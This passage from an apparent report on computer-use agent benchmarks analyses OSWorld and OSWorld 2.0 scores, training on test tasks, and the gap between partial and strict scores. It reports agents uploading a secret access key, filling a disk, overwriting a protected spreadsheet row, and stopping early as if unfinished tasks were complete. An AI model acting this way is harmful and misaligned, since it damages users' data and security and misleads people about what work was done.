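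With this training, Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 41.0% on OSWorld-Verified to 56.7%, even though its step limit fell from 100 to 50. Of the 15.7-point gain, 4.8 points came from a better set of actions, such as holding down Shift while clicking, which some spreadsheet tasks require. Learning from a small set of careful examples added 2.6 points. Learning from the model's own successful runs added 3.1, learning from its mistakes added 3.2, and a second round of both added 1.9.

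Better grounding doesn't explain the gain, because the trained model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of finding small targets, fell from 57.1% to 49.8%. The model also did worse on general tests of image understanding, which the team attributes to unsuitable general training data. More practice brought diminishing returns in a separate test with OpenCUA-72B, where 20,000 training samples added 2.6 points, 226,000 added 6.8 and a million added 8.1.

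Some of EvoCUA's improvement carried over to Windows. Du and colleagues tested EvoCUA-8B and the model it was built from, Qwen3-VL-8B, under the same conditions. EvoCUA-8B scored 7.5 points higher on OSWorld-Verified and 5.2 points higher on Windows Agent Arena. But about two thirds of the Windows tasks are adapted from OSWorld tasks, so the two benchmarks test fairly similar work.

### Practice on the test itself

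Some researchers train models on OSWorld's own tasks. This can be legitimate, since Xie and colleagues offer OSWorld as an environment for "interactive learning" as well as testing. It becomes a problem when a model's score includes the tasks it was trained on and readers compare that score with the scores of models that weren't trained on them.

For *ARPO*, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 128 OSWorld tasks that an existing agent had completed at least once in 16 attempts. The model's score on the full suite rose from 23.5% to 29.9%, or by about 24 tasks. It improved strongly on the kind of tasks used in training but hardly at all on others. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) had a similar result with 32 OSWorld tasks. A small Qwen model earned steadily higher rewards in training but improved little or not at all on the tasks used to check its progress.

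Du and colleagues provide the clearest test. They trained two models on 222 tasks from OSWorld-Verified and held back the other 139, which use Chrome or several applications together. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave a single reward at the end of each run. Their method, ComputerSD, adds feedback on every step. A second model compares the screen before and after each action, judges the action and writes advice. Training uses the judgement and advice to make good parts of the agent's answer more likely and bad parts less likely.

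| Model and training | 222 practised tasks | 139 held-back tasks | Windows Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| With ComputerSD | 47.5% | 27.5% | 24.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 47.3% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.2% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| With ComputerSD | 55.7% | 35.4% | 27.8% |

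With ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL-8B completed about 17 more of the practised tasks and two fewer of the held-back tasks. Its total score still rose from 33.8% to 37.9%, which on its own would look like general progress. ComputerSD improved results on the held-back tasks too, so training on part of a suite can teach skills that apply elsewhere, depending on the method.

Other projects fall between the two approaches. *STEP* (2025) also trained on 128 OSWorld tasks, and *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) ran its reinforcement learning only on OSWorld-Verified but kept two other suites for testing. *Dyna-Think* (2025) edited OSWorld's instructions, starting files and checkers to make new training tasks. *OSGym* (2025) used 244 new tasks written in OSWorld's style. AGI, Inc. acknowledged training on OSWorld tasks for its disputed 76.3% score.

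In these experiments, training on the public tasks added about 2 to 7 points to the total score, and training on large numbers of similar tasks added up to 16. All the models were far smaller and weaker than Fable 5, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from its 86%. But they suggest that practice on similar tasks could be a substantial part of the "newer models" share, and that memorising the public tasks is unlikely to explain most of a 40-point gain.

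Results on other suites are of limited help in explaining the leading models' gains. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was 80.9% on OSWorld-Verified but 41.6% on Windows Agent Arena. Heavy training on OSWorld-like tasks could produce this gap, but faults in the Windows suite or its harness may also be holding scores down, since quite different agents, including GTA1, Agent S3 and UI-TARS-2, all score around 50% there. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) gives 50.6% for UI-TARS-2.

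A better test keeps the goal the same and changes only the software. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) did this on Android phones with 520 combinations of task and app. Across 13 agents, success in the original app didn't reliably carry over to other apps that serve the same purpose. Breaking the goal into smaller steps for the agents made little difference. If desktop agents behave the same way, a model that has practised mostly in LibreOffice and GIMP may do worse in an unfamiliar office program or image editor than its OSWorld score suggests.

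## June to December 2026: harder suites and lower scores

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. A month later, the same model completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the suite's harder successor. By September the best score had doubled to 41.7%. News reports often quote the suite's much higher partial score instead.

### What OSWorld 2.0 tests

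OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original suite. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, roughly ten times as many as agents take on the original tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, XLANG Lab rejected tasks that only repeat an action or join unrelated jobs, because it wanted tasks that are long because their steps depend on each other.

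A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned unfamiliar programs from tutorials and manuals, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. XLANG Lab also used a language model to generate task ideas, but many of them combined unrelated operations or relied on unrealistic files.

The tasks use ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites that XLANG Lab hosts. MailHub stands in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and VaultBank for online banking. The sites have different names so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't go to the real Gmail instead. Redesigns and bot checks broke many of the Chrome tasks in the original suite, but that can't happen on these sites because the lab controls them.

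In ten of the tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and can change what it has to do. In six, information is missing or contradictory, and the agent should ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulates the user and answers only from facts fixed for that task. People checked its replies at 20 points in each of 20 tasks and found all of them reasonable.

After the run, the checker tests an average of 27 checkpoints per task, each with its own weight:

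partial score for a task = weight of the checkpoints met / weight of all checkpoints

The suite's partial score averages these results, and its strict score requires the agent to pass every checkpoint. Epoch AI charts the strict score under the name "binary accuracy". Programs do most of the checking, but a model judges things like whether an email is appropriate. These judgments account for 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of the score for a single task.

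### Filing an expense claim

In one task, the agent must claim back the costs of attending NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and of giving a talk at Stanford. The user has already opened the reimbursement rules and says that the receipts are in MailHub, the charges are in VaultBank, and an earlier claim contains the user's personal details. *OSWorld 2.0* traces the 493 steps one agent took on this task.

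The agent started with the rules, which give a code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference flights. It then searched the inbox for the conference registration, two flight bookings and two Airbnb receipts. One receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent had to pick out the total, $2,353.99.

At step 139 it opened the earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filtered the bank transactions by travel and compared the four charges with the receipts. It then wrote a Python script to put screenshots of the evidence into three documents. It filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

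The agent earned 76% of the credit. It got the location for the daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments. The run counts as a failure in the strict score, and an accounts department might also send the claim back.

A high partial score can be even further from a usable result. In another task, an agent had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. It got the overall dimensions and most of the holes right but the main cylinder's diameter wrong, and earned 35%.

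### The launch results

XLANG Lab tested seven models with a budget of 500 steps per task. It let some models send several actions per step, which it calls batching, and limited others to one.

| Model | Actions per step | Strict score | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
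| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

The suite has only 108 tasks, so these scores are less precise than those on OSWorld-Verified. Opus 4.8's strict score has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so its 7.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Repeated tests are expensive because a single run with Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800.

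GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks when it could batch its actions. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and met every checkpoint in 13% of the tasks, so it earned an average of about 42% of the credit on the rest ((49.5 − 13.0) / 87.0). The tasks it failed were typically less than half done, and few were near misses.

Strict success fell as tasks got longer. The table groups the tasks by how long they should take a person.

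| Human time in minutes | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these four models finished any of the 17 longest tasks. They may still be able to finish such tasks occasionally, since an agent that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 17 about one time in six. The breakdown also leaves out Opus 4.8, the best model at launch.

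Raising the step limit helped some models much more than others. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which combines XLANG Lab's results with later ones, Opus 4.7 sending one action at a time has a partial score of 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% with a limit of 150 and 49.5% with either 300 or 500. It averaged only 95 steps per task, so it usually stopped long before the limit.

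### How agents fail on long tasks

XLANG Lab concluded that agents could carry out individual actions well but lost track of the overall task. They forgot conditions in the instruction, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it.

A purchase-order task shows several of these faults. The agent has to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet, following rules a manager posted in TeamChat. While it works, one message makes an exception for a single item, and a later one raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed one late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows.

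In a visa task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the application. Weaker agents submitted the application without the missing evidence. Opus 4.7 still lost some credit because of a fault in the checker, so even this carefully audited suite sometimes marks correct work as wrong.

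To find out how common such problems were, XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label every run by four models, and people checked the labels. One run can have several labels.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Final result not exactly as required | 85% | 84% |
| Stopped with important work left to do | 83% | 80% |
| Repeated retries or checks without progress | 56% | 91% |
| Drifted from the plan or goal | 48% | 54% |
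| Misread or missed something on the screen | 20% | 46% |
| Limited by steps or time | 1% | 24% |

Both models usually stopped too early, and allowing more steps won't help an agent that treats an unfinished task as complete. A separate analysis found that models spent less than 7% of their effort on detecting and correcting their own mistakes.

Opus 4.7 misread or missed something on the screen in nearly half of its runs, though XLANG Lab says basic control of the interface isn't the problem. The labels don't show how often these errors caused a run to fail. Even so, reading the screen remained a weakness for a model that scored 83% on OSWorld-Verified.

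Some difficulties come from the way agents observe the screen. In one hotel-booking task, the agent has to close an advertisement that moves around the page. It finds the close button in a screenshot, but the advertisement has moved by the time the agent clicks. People can do this easily. Of the tasks that should take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard.

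An agent can also finish a task but cause harmful side effects that the score doesn't count. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab along with a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. XLANG Lab reports such effects separately for some tasks.

### No human success rate to compare with

The median human time of 1.6 hours is a rough estimate. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints. The times are for skilled users, not newcomers like the students who set the original human figure.

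*OSWorld 2.0* gives no human success rate to compare with the agents' scores. Two annotators worked through each task during quality control, and XLANG Lab removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous. This shows that people can do the tasks, but not how often a newcomer would meet all 27 or so checkpoints on the first attempt.

A newcomer's strict score could be well below 100%. On the original suite, the students passed only about half of the tasks that took people more than three minutes. A person copying receipts and account codes for an hour and a half has many chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough to fail. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) states that agents have overtaken people on many suites, including some with difficult long tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has no published human rate to support such a claim.

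### Scores since June and the August revision

StateAct raised Opus 4.8's strict score to 26.9%, and newer models soon did better. By 3 September, Yutori listed partial scores of 62.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66.9% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced the same 72.6% for Astra, so its figure is a partial score. The highest was 77.9%, for Claude Fable 5.1, but on a different version of the tasks.

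When XLANG Lab corrects a task, it publishes a new release of the suite and leaves the old one unchanged. The tasks, websites, code and virtual machine stay the same within each release, and XLANG Lab warns that scores are comparable only within one release. The launch results use the release of 24 June 2026. This policy largely meets Epoch AI's objection to the later changes in OSWorld-Verified.

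Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on a benchmark release from August. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), the task files in that release differ from those in earlier releases, so Anthropic compared only its own models. Two of those models also have lower scores on Yutori's list.

| Model | Partial score on Yutori's list | Partial score, August release | Strict score, August release |
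|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | 72.9% | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The lower figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5 probably come from an earlier release of the tasks. Both models scored higher on the August tasks, by 6.8 and 4.8 points respectively. Anthropic may also have changed its harness or settings, so the new task files may not explain the whole difference.

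On Yutori's list, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 7.3 points. On the August release, its lead is only 2.5 points, or 2.1 points (about two tasks) in the strict score. XLANG Lab's release numbers allow fair comparisons, but only if people who republish the scores include them.

Anthropic's scores could also understate what its models can do. Both Fable models scored zero whenever their safeguards against misuse stepped in.

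### How 73% became a success rate

On 29 August 2026, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported that Simular's new agent, Sai, had a "73% success rate". Cross took this to mean that an agent could handle about three quarters of such tasks without human help.

Sai's 73% is almost certainly a partial score. Cross compares it with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.57% for Opus 5, which closely match the partial scores on Yutori's list. Opus 5's strict score was only 39.6%, even on the August release. A strict score of 73% would have been far above every other strict result from that summer.

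Fable 5's partial score was 72.9%, but it finished only 39 of the 108 tasks (36.1%). If Sai's results were similar, it also finished about 39 tasks, compared with the 79 it would have finished at a success rate of 73%.

The difference affects the article's business case, which assumes that people would handle the other 27% of tasks. At Fable 5's strict score, they would have to find and correct mistakes in about 64%. Agents don't usually flag incomplete claims or reports, so someone may have to check all of them.

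Readers would make the same mistake if they compared GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% with the human figure for the original suite, which is mostly a count of finished tasks.

### Other successors

Other new suites are difficult for different reasons. WeaveBench's tasks need both the screen and code, and the best score is 41.2%. That is close to Fable 5.1's strict score on OSWorld 2.0, but WeaveBench's judge looks at how the agent worked, whereas OSWorld 2.0 grades the final state.

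MyPCBench has 184 tasks set on one simulated user's computer. They are much shorter than the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging 45.8 steps per task on MyPCBench and 253.3 on OSWorld 2.0. Much of the difficulty is in knowing where the user keeps things.

Agents' Last Exam covers professional work in general, and agents can use a terminal, files, code and web services as well as the screen. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, only 34% of the exam's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. A higher score may therefore come from better programming or subject knowledge, without any improvement in using graphical software.

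The two leading models released in November 2026 can be compared on this suite. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the areas covered.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. The article also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost 5% as much as Fable 5.2's. Fable 5.2's score excludes nine tasks in which another model intervened, so the two models' scores don't cover exactly the same tasks.

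Long tasks also make suites harder to shorten. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for the smallest set of tasks that would rank agents in nearly the same order as the full set. They needed only 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks, which cut testing time by 85%, but 52 of the 63 OSWorld 2.0 tasks they started with. Many of the older tasks evidently separate agents in the same way, while most of the newer ones add information that the others don't.

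### Did the old scores overstate what agents could do?

Opus 4.8 scored 83% on the original suite but 20.6% on the new one. XLANG Lab argues that high scores on the original suite overstate real progress because its tasks are short and rarely involve more than one or two applications. But Opus 4.8 may have scored lower simply because the new suite tests a different ability.

Some models look worse than their old scores suggested. The table compares results on the repaired original suite with launch results on OSWorld 2.0 for four models that took one action per step.

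| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial | OSWorld 2.0, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 22.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 22.3% | 4.6% |

All four models score within about three points of each other on OSWorld-Verified, but Sonnet 4.6 has nearly twice the partial score of the others on the longer tasks. The three Chinese models may have been trained more on tasks like OSWorld's, or they may be worse at keeping track of long tasks. XLANG Lab also used different settings, running Qwen without extended reasoning and giving MiniMax a lower output limit per step.

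Agents with similar scores near the top of OSWorld can also differ widely on OSWorld 2.0. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, which count partial credit and use the same infrastructure for every agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both reached 91.6% on OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, Gemini's best result was about 60% and Astra's was 76.9%. Raising Gemini's reasoning effort from low to medium left its OSWorld score at 91.6% but increased its OSWorld 2.0 score from 35.3% to 59.9%.

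Longer tasks would lower scores even if each step were no harder. GPT-5.5 completed 78.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which take people about two minutes each. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 is 48 times as long, and GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the tasks in that suite. If the median task were a chain of 48 short ones with independent failures, the model would finish it about once in 100,000 attempts (0.787^48), so a long task evidently isn't equivalent to a chain of separate short tests. Many of the short tests in the original suite also had faulty checkers or unclear instructions.

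The calculation also works in reverse. To finish 13% of tasks that are 48 times as long, an agent needs a success rate of about 96% on each two-minute stretch:

0.13^(1/48) ≈ 0.958

An agent can therefore work very reliably over short periods and still score low on long tasks, but length can't fully explain the low scores. At 95.8% per stretch, an agent would finish a 30-minute task about 53% of the time, but GPT-5.5 finished only 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. These shorter tasks must contain difficulties that were rare in the original suite, such as moving windows, contradictory documents and messages that arrive late.

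The better explanation for most of the drop is therefore that OSWorld 2.0 also tests whether agents can remember conditions, watch for changes and check the result. The earlier scores were roughly accurate for short, well-defined tasks on a few programs, but they were a misleading forecast of how often an agent could take over an afternoon's office work, more so for some models than for others.

### How fast the new scores are rising

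The best strict score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 20.6% to 41.7% in about ten weeks. A similar rise on the original suite, from 22.0% to 42.5%, took six months (October 2024 to April 2025). At face value, the rate of improvement has more than doubled.

Much of that speed comes from which models XLANG Lab tested first. The launch results did not include Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, the same month the suite came out. Fable 5 later scored 36.1% on the August release, and Fable 5.1, released three months after it, scored 41.7%. The gain was 5.6 points, or six tasks, which is too few for a precise estimate of the rate. It works out to about 1.9 points a month, slightly slower than the original suite's average of 2.6 between April 2024 and August 2026.

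Developers whose models started further behind have gained more. On Yutori's list, Moonshot AI's partial score rose from 22.1% with Kimi K2.6 to 58.3% with Kimi K3 over the summer, and Google's rose from 33.8% with Gemini 3.6 Flash to 59.0% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The August revision raised the scores of the two models tested on both versions by only five to seven points, so it can't explain gains of 25 to 36 points. In early September, Kimi K3's partial score was higher than that of Opus 4.8, the best model at launch.
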